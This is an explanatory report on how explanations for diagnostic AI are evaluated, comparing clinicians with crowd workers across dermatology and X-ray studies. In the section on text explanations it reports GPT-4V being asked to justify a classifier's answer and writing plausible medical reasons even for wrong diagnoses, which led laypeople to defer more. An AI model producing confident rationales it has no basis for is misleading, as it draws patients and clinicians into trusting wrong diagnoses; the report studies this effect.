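# Testing explanations for diagnostic AI with clinicians and with crowd workers

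## Explanations in diagnostic AI and the people who test them

A diagnostic AI system takes data about a patient, such as a photograph, a scan or a row of laboratory values, and returns a prediction about disease. Most systems that read images are neural networks, which compute their output from millions of numerical weights. No one can tell from those weights why the system made a particular diagnosis, so developers often add an explanation. In this report, an explanation is anything the system shows with its prediction to give a reason for it, such as a colored overlay or a paragraph of text. A confidence score alone ("melanoma, 87%") is not an explanation, because it gives no reason. The field that develops methods for producing explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

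Many explanations in medical AI are meant for clinicians, the trained health professionals who make or contribute to diagnoses, but researchers have often tested them on laypeople, who have no medical training. Laypeople are much easier to find than radiologists, and the easiest to find are crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many other explanations have not been tested on people at all. Critics of these practices argue that clinicians should help design the explanations and take part in testing them. Judging that argument requires knowing what the explanations consist of and what they are supposed to achieve.

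### One photograph, five kinds of explanation

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that classifies a photograph of a mole as either a nevus, which is harmless, or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They pooled 16 datasets with 108,585 images of skin conditions and trained a network to separate the two classes about equally well on light and dark skin. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on nevi and on melanomas, was 85%. The network turns each photograph into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarizes the visual features it has detected, and uses the embedding to compute a probability of melanoma. The system could display only "melanoma" and a percentage. In an experiment, the participants who see only this form the prediction-only arm, which researchers need to separate the effect of an explanation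 from the effect of the prediction itself.

A heat map is the most familiar addition for images. Xu and colleagues made theirs with Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. A deep layer of the network represents the photograph as a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the melanoma score would respond to a small change in it, adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values. The user sees the mole under a translucent layer of color, warmest where the image contributed most to the score. A warm patch on the edge of the mole shows the user where to look, but not whether the edge mattered for its shape, its color or something else. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) points to growing evidence that such maps often miss the features that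 matter for diagnosis and that artifacts in the picture can affect them.

Feature attribution gives each input a number, and it suits tables better than pictures. Suppose the clinic's system receives the patient's age and two measurements of the mole instead of a photograph. SHAP, the most popular method of this kind, starts with the average prediction over all patients. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) explains that each feature then raises or lowers the score, and that these contributions bring it exactly to the final prediction. For example, if the average is 20%, a diameter of 9 millimeters might add 25 points, an irregular border add 20, and the patient's youth subtract 5, for a prediction of 60%. To find one feature's contribution, SHAP considers the features entering the calculation in every possible order and averages how far the prediction moves when that feature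 enters. In practice it approximates this average because the number of orders grows so quickly. The user sees a bar chart. An older method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula that imitates the model for cases close to this patient's. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME makes the copies by blanking out patches, and the user sees which patches affected the prediction most.

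The similar-case retrieval system of Xu and colleagues measures the distance between the embedding of a new mole and those of the training images, then displays three close neighbors, two with the patient's skin tone and one with the opposite tone. All three have the label that the classifier predicted. If the classifier mistakes a nevus for a melanoma, the user sees it next to three real melanomas and never sees the harmless moles that look just as similar.

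A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the prediction to another class. For the table of measurements, a counterfactual might be that the system would have predicted a nevus if the diameter had been 5 millimeters instead of 9. A photograph has no separate measurements to change, so the system has to produce or find another picture. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) used a similar idea, showing people exemplars, which the classifier puts in the same class as the patient's lesion, and counter-exemplars, which it puts in a different class.

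The newest kind of explanation is text from a language model. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, the photograph and their own classifier's answer, and asked it only for reasons supporting that answer. They did this even when the answer was wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook an atypical but benign nevus for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote in support, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounds medically plausible. But GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's internal workings. It wrote a justification for the answer it was given, and would have written one for the opposite answer if given that instead.

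Even when a single model both diagnoses and explains, its explanation can be rated highly when its diagnosis is wrong. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists rated the written reasoning of several such models. LLaVA-Med and MedGemma often scored near the top of the scale for factuality, whether or not their final diagnosis was correct.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and trust

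Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. With the mole, over-reliance on a wrong "nevus" leaves a cancer in place, and over-reliance on a wrong "melanoma" leads to a needless biopsy. Under-reliance means ignoring a correct warning or reassurance.

An explanation can reduce one of these errors while increasing the other. If it makes people agree with the AI more often, whether the AI is right or wrong, under-reliance falls and over-reliance rises. A label reading "this system makes mistakes" may do the reverse. Neither helps people tell a good prediction from a bad one, which an explanation should help them do and a bare prediction does not. A good explanation should therefore reduce both errors, so that people agree with the AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

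Average accuracy can hide whether an explanation helps people recognize wrong predictions or only makes them agree more often. In the experiment of Xu and colleagues, each layperson judged 12 pictures, and the classifier was right on ten of them. Suppose an explanation raised agreement by 10 percentage points on every picture, whether or not the classifier was right. In a two-way choice, agreeing with a wrong prediction is an error, so accuracy would rise by 10 × (10/12 − 2/12), or about 6.7 points. The explanation would look useful even though it only made people more compliant. If the classifier had been right on only six pictures, the same increase in agreement would not have improved accuracy at all. A study therefore has to report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions to show which effect an explanation had.

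Many studies measure trust instead, usually with a questionnaire, but simple compliance would also raise trust. Volunteers in the 2021 skin-lesion study reported more confidence in the classifier after seeing exemplars and counter-exemplars on all questions but one, and the study counted this as a benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted the system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave text and marked image regions than when it gave predictions alone. Whether they should have trusted it more depends on the cases where it was wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians made 736 paired decisions on dermatology questions with a language model that cited its sources. They did not know in advance that the researchers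 had included items with a wrong answer or wrong citations.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the standard vocabulary for testing explanations. They sorted tests into three levels by how closely each resembles real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users doing their real task. For a dermatologist's tool, dermatologists diagnose moles with and without the explanation, and the researchers count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count a shortened or partial version of the task as application-grounded, provided that domain experts perform it. They recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human helps another human with the same task.

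Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, who may be laypeople, on simplified tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they use the input and the explanation to predict the model's output, regardless of the correct answer. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Later experiments have cast doubt on how well success at these proxy tasks carries over to actual decisions.

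Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A computer scores the explanation by some formal property, such as how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most suitable once experiments with people had validated the type of model, or when a method was too immature to test with people.

They allowed simplified tests with laypeople largely for practical reasons. Experiments with the target community can be hard to arrange, while laypeople are a bigger pool of participants and cost less than highly trained experts. A scientific reason was that a simple task lets the experimenter control complications when studying a general question, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. In their view, a paper's claim should match its type of evaluation, so a paper about a particular application should include a test in that application or on a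 closely related task. They did not offer simplified tests as proof of clinical value.

Doshi-Velez and Kim list the user's expertise among the factors likely to change what explanation a person needs, and note that experts group information into larger units and may prefer a bigger, more sophisticated model that confirms what they know. They expected that researchers could isolate each factor in human-grounded experiments on simulated tasks. This is plausible for time pressure, because an experimenter can set a time limit for anyone. Medical expertise is harder to isolate this way, because it takes years to acquire and a sample of crowd workers has almost none of it to vary.

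The level of a test also depends on who the product is for. A realistic trial with laypeople is application-grounded for a phone app that tells the public whether a mole looks suspicious, but at best human-grounded for a tool that a family doctor will use.

### How often anyone tests, and on whom

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the papers across the whole field that test explainability with people. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of scientific literature, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning", excluding reviews, workshop papers and work not in English. They found 18,254 papers. A narrower search for signs of human testing left 253, which they scored by hand. Sixteen were off topic and 109 contained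 no evaluation with people. The remaining 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included evaluation with people.

That figure is very likely too low. The narrower search counted a paper only if its title or abstract had "human", "user" or a close variant just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list omits "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with twelve radiologists", and used none of the listed phrases, would have been counted as having no human evidence. Suh and colleagues concede that the search may be imprecise but reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which they cite, covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five included an evaluation with users. The true share depends heavily on which papers one counts,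 but human testing is not the norm in any of these counts.

Of the 128 papers counted as positive cases, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many recruited college students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some of the papers that did recruit domain experts had only two or three.

For medicine the best count comes from Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. In May 2024 they searched five databases for peer-reviewed papers that combined terms for explainable AI with terms for user evaluation. The search returned 13,860 records, 5,633 of them duplicates, and screening left 274 papers on health care. They then removed 192 of these:

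| Main reason for removal | Papers |
|---|---|
| No user study | 84 |
| No evaluation of the explanation itself | 39 |
| A simulated AI in place of a trained model | 19 |
| Missing details of the study | 19 |
| Participants without relevant knowledge for the task | 18 |
| No AI component | 12 |
| No peer review | 1 |

Eighty-two studies remained. The search terms favored papers about user testing, so 82 out of 274 is not a reliable estimate of the share of medical explanation papers with a proper user test, and it is remarkable that 84 papers still had no user study. Of the 82 studies, 75 included people with formal medical knowledge, a group in which the review counts students and residents, but this is unsurprising because the reviewers had already removed 18 studies with unsuitable participants. Compared with the 82 that passed, those 18 suggest that a little under a fifth of otherwise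 usable medical studies relied on people without relevant knowledge. In one example, users from outside medicine judged a breast cancer prediction. This is a rough estimate, as a paper could fail on several grounds and the table gives only one. Among these papers, not testing the explanation on anyone was several times more common than testing it on the wrong people, which is the complaint about crowd workers.

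The studies that passed were small. About half of those with purely quantitative designs (21 studies) had 16 participants or fewer. Fifty-eight of the 82 studies showed participants some form of feature importance, and the most common methods were SHAP (17 studies) and Grad-CAM (7). Only four studies set out to compare one explanation method with another, so developers will find little evidence on whether doctors do better with a heat map or with similar cases.

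Other reviews have also found that domain experts rarely take part. Röber and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 512 articles by Saarela and Podgorelec, in which almost 60% had no evaluation and 8% had a qualitative evaluation with domain experts. Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis (2023), in *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain*, reviewed 198 medical articles published up to October 2022 and found very few that reported physicians' participation. They looked closely at ten in which experts had helped to design or assess the system. Each involved between one and 21 experts, and experts had contributed to the design in only three.

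Recruiting the right participants is not enough either. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three board-certified dermatologists each read one report about the system and five about individual lesions, then rated them on qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. Their ratings can reveal a report that makes no clinical sense, but not whether a dermatologist would catch the system's mistakes, because the questionnaire asked only for opinions of the reports and didn't include a diagnostic task.

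### The argument in three claims

The case for involving clinicians comes down to this:

1. Clinicians use explanations differently from laypeople.
2. The difference can change which explanation looks best.
3. Clinicians should therefore take part in designing and testing explanations meant for them.

Xu and colleagues argue that a layperson uses an explanation to form a belief, while a physician uses it to check a hypothesis against what they already know. For example, a physician who reads that a mole's border is irregular can look at the border and disagree, while a layperson has little basis for doing so. Consistent with this, language-model text made laypeople in their experiments defer more to the AI, while primary care physicians largely withstood its errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the journal version of the study, adds that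 the effect "fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training".

The two groups might still choose the same explanations. Every kind of explanation might sway clinicians less than crowd workers, by about the same amount. The heat map that ranked first with crowd workers would then also rank first with dermatologists, though by a smaller margin, and a developer choosing the best of several designs could keep using the cheap crowd-worker test. The argument depends on cases where the order changes, or where an explanation that helps one group harms the other. Such cases are hard to find because so few studies compare methods at all.

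The conclusion covers both testing and design, which need different support. Testing with clinicians is justified if the order changes often enough, and a wrong choice does enough damage, to warrant recruiting scarce and expensive participants. Involving them in design also requires that they can tell developers something useful that a later test would reveal too late or not at all. This is uncertain because clinicians, like other people, can like an explanation that doesn't improve their accuracy. Clinicians also differ in expertise. For the photograph of the mole, a dermatologist is a task expert, meaning someone who specializes in the task being tested, and a family doctor is not, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

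## How medical knowledge changes the effect of an explanation

### Checking a diagnosis or forming one

Orson Xu, who led the dermatology experiment with laypeople and primary care physicians, thinks clinicians come to the AI with a diagnosis of their own (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). If his interpretation of the results is right, a clinician looking at a photograph of a mole would check the AI's explanation against that diagnosis, while a layperson would form a belief from the explanation.

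A clinician looks at a mole and thinks it is probably a nevus before seeing the AI's prediction. If the prediction is also a nevus, the clinician has little reason to study the explanation. If the prediction is melanoma and the explanation is an irregular border, the clinician looks at the border again. The clinician then has reason to reconsider the diagnosis if the border is irregular, or to distrust the AI on this case if it is smooth.

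A layperson starts with a weak guess or none. They can look at the mole's border too, but they don't know how irregular a harmless mole's border can be. They can judge only whether the AI's reason sounds sensible, and that reason may become the main basis for their answer.

On this account, clinicians are influenced mostly by whether an explanation is sound, and laypeople mostly by whether it is convincing. An explanation can be convincing without being sound, as when GPT-4V wrote fluent arguments for wrong answers. Timing should also matter, because someone who has not yet made a diagnosis has nothing to check the explanation against. Zewe reports that users in Xu's experiment did defer more when the explanation came before their own diagnosis.

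### What each reader can detect

Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and its heat map highlights the shoulder most strongly. A radiologist will suspect an error, and many laypeople might too, because they know that pneumonia affects the lungs. But if the heat map highlights the wrong part of the lung, only the radiologist is likely to notice.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of explanations on 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Participants saw X-rays showing either pneumonia or a pneumothorax, which is air trapped outside the lung. The researchers drew the heat maps themselves, over either relevant or irrelevant parts of the image. Each map came with a very high or very low score for how faithfully it described the model's behavior. Participants then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

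Among doctors who had classified all the X-rays correctly, a map on irrelevant tissue lowered the rating by 1.81 points when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.11 when it was low. The corresponding differences for the students were 0.23 and 0, neither significant. The same experiment included a butterfly task, for which the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, how to tell males from females. In that task, only the students rated models lower for misplaced maps. Knowledge of the task therefore seems to matter more than being a doctor, at least when a few minutes of teaching can supply that knowledge.

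The doctors' ratings did not depend significantly on the faithfulness score. They checked whether the marked region made medical sense, which does not show whether the model used it. A well-placed map can therefore reassure a doctor about a model that reached its answer in some other way.

A written explanation may name a sign that is absent from the image. Anyone can catch a crude mismatch, such as a mention of blue patches on a plain brown mole. A claim that the mole has an "irregular border" is harder to check, because the reader has to know how much variation is normal.

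Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, studied this kind of knowledge in a non-medical task. They recruited 96 native English speakers through Prolific and showed them a neural network's classifications of handwritten numerals, some in familiar Arabic numerals and others in Kannada, an Indian script. Each classification came with three similar examples from the training data. Participants also had a labeled reference image for every numeral, so they could compare shapes in either script. They already knew how much a handwritten Arabic 3 can vary and still be a 3, but they had no such knowledge of the Kannada numerals.

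Participants recognized 77% of the network's errors in the familiar script and 43% in the unfamiliar one. For correct classifications, the figures were almost 100% and 90%, so lacking knowledge of the script impaired their judgments more when the AI was wrong. The same people judged both scripts, so the gap cannot be due to differences in pay, motivation or general ability, which complicate comparisons between doctors and crowd workers. However, everyone saw the similar examples, so the experiment cannot show whether these helped or hurt.

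A missing rival diagnosis is the hardest flaw to notice. An explanation may correctly list several signs of melanoma but leave out that seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, can look much the same. The reader has to think of the alternative unprompted, and a layperson can think only of diseases they have heard of. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, showed 750 laypeople a video of a symptom checker, a chatbot that asks about symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. Of the 195 who left comments, 59 feared that it might have missed a more serious disease. Such a general worry applies to every diagnosis, so it does not help anyone pick out the wrong ones.

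### When a more convincing explanation improves accuracy

Readers who cannot detect errors may still gain from an explanation, provided that the AI is usually right. Let q be the share of cases that the AI gets right, r the chance that the user ends up right when the AI is right, and w the chance that the user ends up right when the AI is wrong. Then:

accuracy = q·r + (1−q)·w

With only two possible diagnoses, under-reliance is 1−r and over-reliance is 1−w. Suppose that an explanation, compared with the prediction-only arm, raises r by Δr and lowers w by d. It improves accuracy only if

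q·Δr > (1−q)·d

or, rearranged, if q is greater than d/(Δr + d). That fraction is the break-even accuracy of the AI. An explanation that raises both r and w has no break-even point, because it helps whatever the AI's accuracy.

In an invented example, an explanation raises r from 0.75 to 0.90 and lowers w from 0.60 to 0.35 for a layperson. For a clinician, it raises r from 0.90 to 0.92 and lowers w from 0.80 to 0.75.

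| User | AI's accuracy (q) | Accuracy with prediction only | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Layperson | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Clinician | 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.886 |
| Clinician | 0.6 | 0.860 | 0.852 |

With the better AI, the layperson gains seven points even though over-reliance rises from 40% to 65%. With the explanation, the layperson still scores slightly below the 0.80 they would get by copying the AI. The clinician scores well above the AI because they correct most of its mistakes, so anything that lowers w reduces the main benefit of having a clinician.

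The break-even accuracy is 62.5% for the layperson and about 71% for the clinician. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the explanation would raise the layperson's accuracy by three percentage points and lower the clinician's by 0.1 percentage points. The explanation would therefore be recommended after a crowd study but show no benefit in a clinician study.

A study's results also depend heavily on which cases the researcher picks. The network used by Ford and Keane was about 96% accurate, but they chose 12 correct and 9 incorrect classifications for each script, so q was 0.57. A study has to include a larger share of errors than normal to have enough of them to estimate w. Its average accuracy is then a poor guide to ordinary use, but the reader can put the measured r and w into the formula with a realistic q.

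The formula counts all errors equally. A missed melanoma is worse than a needless biopsy, so a hospital might reject an explanation that raises average accuracy but leads to more missed cancers.

### Experiments on knowledge and trust

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared people who had at least a year of university coursework in entomology with students who knew little about insects. The analysis included 111 participants, who each reviewed 40 photographs of insects and related animals. The classifier was simulated. An entomologist on the team wrote 19 correct labels and 21 incorrect ones, and marked the parts of each photograph that she would use to identify the animal. The marked parts were sensible even when the label was wrong, so participants needed to know the animals to detect most errors.

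Half the participants in each group saw all the correct labels first, and half saw all the incorrect ones first. They rated their trust after every five photographs. The novices trusted the system about equally in both orders and overestimated its accuracy, which was 47.5%. The experienced participants who began with correct labels trusted the system at first and lost trust as the errors appeared. Those who began with errors distrusted it at first, and most continued to do so even though all the later labels were correct. Of these 27 people, 8 described their trust as rising, and 11 expressed strong distrust throughout. One noticed the improvement but called the earlier misidentifications "too scandalous".

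The experiment supports the claim that people need knowledge to notice errors. It also shows that people who notice errors may keep distrusting an AI after it improves, which could lead clinicians to reject correct predictions. But Nourani and colleagues measured trust rather than diagnoses, and they had no group that saw predictions without heat maps, so the heat maps may have had no effect.

Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, built an AI decision aid, tested it online, and found that users with more expertise trusted it less. They concluded that explanations are vital for experts and perhaps overrated for users with little expertise. According to Ford and Keane's summary, explanations raised experts' trust but not non-experts'. If laypeople form their beliefs from explanations, we would expect the reverse.

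The two findings are compatible if the effect of medical knowledge depends on the explanation's format. A layperson can form a belief from a paragraph in plain language, but may not be able to form one from a heat map or a chart of unfamiliar measurements. This reading fits the finding that students ignored the position of heat maps on X-rays. If it is right, tests with crowd workers will overestimate the effect of written explanations on clinicians and may miss the effect of technical ones. No experiment described here tests this directly.

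Woodcock and colleagues studied differences in knowledge among laypeople. In their video, a chatbot diagnosed either migraine, which affects about one person in seven, or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. It then gave either no explanation or one of three: the main symptoms, the number of people with these symptoms who had received the diagnosis, or a counterfactual. Participants answered 12 questions about their trust in what they had been told.

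The type of explanation made no significant difference for migraine (P = .65). The difference for temporal arteritis was also not significant, though it came closer (P = .09). Woodcock and colleagues interpret this as a sign that explanations matter little to laypeople who already know the disease and more to those who don't. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A lower P value for one disease does not show that the effects differ. The researchers also inferred knowledge from how common each disease is, and the diseases differed in other ways. Of those shown temporal arteritis, 90% thought it at least moderately serious, compared with 30% for migraine. Even with no explanation, responses differed significantly between the two diseases. Because the chatbot's diagnosis fitted the symptoms, the study also could not measure over-reliance.

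Better evidence comes from experiments that vary what people know or whether the explanation is correct. Ford and Keane describe one by Dikmen and Burns, in which non-experts made lending decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who also received information on why each factor mattered made fewer risky investments, at times against the AI's advice, and trusted it less. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that deliberately incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help, particularly if they were non-experts. This is what we would expect if knowledge helps people check explanations, although the experiment did not involve diagnosing diseases.

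### Overconfidence and skipped explanations

Having a diagnosis in mind can also make a clinician reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experts discounted advice even when it was better than their own judgment. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their initial diagnosis. In the formula, such users have a high w and a low r. A study that tests only the AI's mistakes would overestimate how well they judge its advice.

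Expertise does not always lead people to reject all AI advice, however. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied skilled players who answered quiz questions with AI help. They missed useful help on 3.9% of opportunities and were misled on 1.7%, so under-reliance was the more common error. But stronger players were better than weaker ones at judging when to rely on the AI, and trust improved over the rounds. Unlike many clinicians, quiz players soon find out whether an answer was right, which may help them learn when to rely on the AI.

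A bad explanation can still mislead people who know the subject. Before their study with Kannada, Ford, Keane and others ran an experiment using only familiar numerals, which every participant was an expert at reading. They compared people who saw similar examples as explanations with people who saw none. Ford and Keane report that the examples made participants rate the network's errors as slightly less incorrect, though they still recognized them as errors. The examples did not change ratings of correct classifications. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

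An explanation may both help and harm the same person. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, had 200 people classify prices with an AI, with or without an explanation of which features mattered. The explanations directly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but they also increased trust in the AI's competence, which worked against this benefit. A clinician might likewise spot a flaw in one explanation but stop looking closely after a run of sensible ones.

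A clinician may also not read the explanation. Someone who recognizes a disease within seconds and has a full waiting room gains little from a paragraph that supports the same conclusion. Nourani and colleagues observed that their participants tended to consult the explanation when they met an error but not necessarily when they thought the system was right. Crowd workers skip explanations too. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that online participants often spent little time on them. A crowd worker may want to finish a paid task, while a clinician may already be confident of the answer. Skipping a misleading explanation protects a clinician as well as reading and rejecting it does, but a clinician who skips explanations will also miss helpful ones.

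### Predictions that separate the accounts

Clinicians may resist bad explanations because they check them, because they overrate their own judgment, or because they don't read them. A researcher can tell these causes apart by varying the quality of the explanation while keeping the AI's prediction the same. The table shows the expected change in how often people accept the AI's answer, compared with people who see only the prediction.

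| How the user treats the explanation | Sound explanation | Explanation with a visible medical flaw | Plausible explanation for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks it against a diagnosis | Rises | Falls, even if the AI is right | May rise |
| Forms a diagnosis from it | Rises | Rises if it sounds convincing | Rises |
| Is overconfident | Barely changes | Barely changes | Barely changes |
| Skips it | No change | No change | No change |

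Someone who checks an explanation may reject a correct prediction because the explanation is flawed, so checking can itself cause errors. The doctors who gave models lower ratings for misplaced heat maps did something similar, even though the researchers had told them that every model was 97% accurate.

Overconfident users and those who skip explanations would have similar results in the table. Viewing times would help to distinguish them, as would a version of the task that makes everyone read the explanation. If clinicians accept more correct predictions in that version, they had been skipping explanations. If they read a sound explanation and still keep a wrong first diagnosis, overconfidence is the more likely cause. To test for this, the researcher has to record a diagnosis before showing the AI's answer. But committing to a diagnosis may itself make people defer less to the AI, so some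 participants should see its answer from the start.

Knowledge and confidence also need separate measures, because a person can have either without the other. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* measured both the actual skill of 529 players of a decision game and how familiar they said they were with the task. If checking protects clinicians, actual skill should predict who rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, while confidence without skill should lead people to reject both.

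## Experiments that compare clinicians with laypeople

Finding out whether crowd workers would choose the wrong explanation for clinicians requires testing several explanations on both groups. Xu and colleagues did this with 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Their paper, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on August 4, 2026. The figures below come from the December 2025 preprint. Columbia DBMI reports the same main results for laypeople from the journal version.

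### Two groups, two tasks

The laypeople came from Prolific and from Facebook groups in the spring of 2024. The researchers first taught them the ABCDE rule, a checklist for recognizing melanoma by its asymmetry, border, color, diameter and evolution, and gave them two practice questions. Participants then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a nevus or a melanoma. The AI was right on 10 of the 12, which is close to its accuracy outside the experiment.

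The physicians had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses, using an auto-complete list of 445 diseases. Ten of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, and the other two came from a set of 30 further conditions. On average the AI was right on 9.5 of the 12, or 79%. The model's balanced accuracy across the four main diseases was only 48%, so the researchers had to select pictures on which it did unusually well to reach 79%. A physician using the same model in a clinic would see far more errors.

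The medical students did the same task as the physicians. The physicians came from networks at Boston Medical Center and Stanford and from online platforms for doctors, and had practiced for six years on average. The screening was not perfect, since the regression tables show that at least one person in the physician sample gave their age as under 18.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and a confidence score, and each of the others added a heat map, three similar cases or a text written by GPT-4V. They also randomly assigned each participant to a human-first or AI-first order. Human-first participants diagnosed each picture alone, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer. AI-first participants saw the AI's output from the start, then reviewed their answer with it hidden. Only the human-first participants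 gave an unaided answer, so the gains reported below are the differences between their two answers. If the groups were equal in size, each combination of display and order had about 78 laypeople but only 19 physicians.

### Laypeople followed the text whether the AI was right or wrong

With AI help, laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Looking at each picture twice probably explains little of this 6.1-point gain, because laypeople who saw the AI's output from the start were 5.4 points more accurate on their first answer than those who answered alone.

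The table shows how many percentage points laypeople gained or lost with each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. The overall figure for text follows from the accuracy formula in the previous section, with ten of 12 predictions right:

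10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 ≈ 7.7

Wrong predictions hurt laypeople more than correct ones helped them, and laypeople benefited overall only because the AI was usually right. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes the same point in Zewe's article.

Compared with the prediction alone, text explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, text would give laypeople a higher average than the prediction alone whenever the AI's accuracy, q, was above about 58%, the point where 4.8q equals 6.5(1−q). The AI would need to be more accurate than that to help laypeople in the first place. Compared with no AI, the break-even accuracy is 21.1/(13.4 + 21.1), or 61%, for text, and 63% for the prediction alone. Text would therefore give the higher average whenever the AI was good enough to help.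 The effects might not stay the same, though, since people may defer less to an AI whose mistakes they notice.

The average also obscures a difference between benign and cancerous lesions. With AI help, laypeople's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on nevi but by only 0.5 points on melanomas (P = .55), so the AI reduced their false alarms but did not help them find more cancers.

The evidence that text makes laypeople more likely to follow the AI is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more accurate. Text significantly widened the gap between laypeople's performance when the AI was right and when it was wrong (P = .03), as we would expect if they simply followed the AI more often. Its overall advantage over the prediction alone was not significant (P = .10), nor was its advantage when the AI was right (P = .18) or its disadvantage when the AI was wrong (P = .11).

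Laypeople also seem to have paid little attention to the quality of the text. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness, with only fair to moderate agreement. When the AI was right but the explanation had poor ratings, laypeople with text gained about 9 points more than those with similar cases and about 11 more than those with heat maps. When the AI was wrong and the explanation had good ratings, laypeople with text lost 12 points more than those with heat maps. An explanation for a wrong diagnosis can get good ratings if it describes features that are in the picture. People who form a diagnosis from the explanation would behave this way.

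Part of the effect may depend on how the researchers produced the text. They prompted GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else. Laypeople therefore read a short list of confident reasons, in terms they had learned from the tutorial a few minutes earlier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. They used GPT-4V in March 2024, more than two years before the journal article appeared. A newer model might describe the picture more accurately or give more persuasive reasons for a wrong answer.

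For apps aimed at the public, Xu and colleagues suggest that similar cases may be safer than text, because the user has to compare pictures actively. By their figures, using similar cases would lower average accuracy by 1.4 points and reduce the loss from a wrong prediction by about 4 points.

### Did physicians resist the AI's errors?

The physicians had no patient history and could not examine the skin. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct for only 11.5% of pictures, and one of their three answers was correct for 16.1%. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 points, to about 33% and 60%. Wrong predictions changed the accuracy of their first diagnosis by no more than about two points with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, and Zewe reports that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance".

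The experiment could hardly have shown a different result. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time cannot lose more than 11.5 percentage points of accuracy, even if they copy every wrong prediction, and laypeople lost more than that with all four displays. Each display had about 19 human-first physicians, who saw an average of 2.5 wrong predictions each, so the AI could mislead physicians on about 48 answers per display. At the average unaided accuracy, only five or six of those answers were correct before the physician saw the AI's output.

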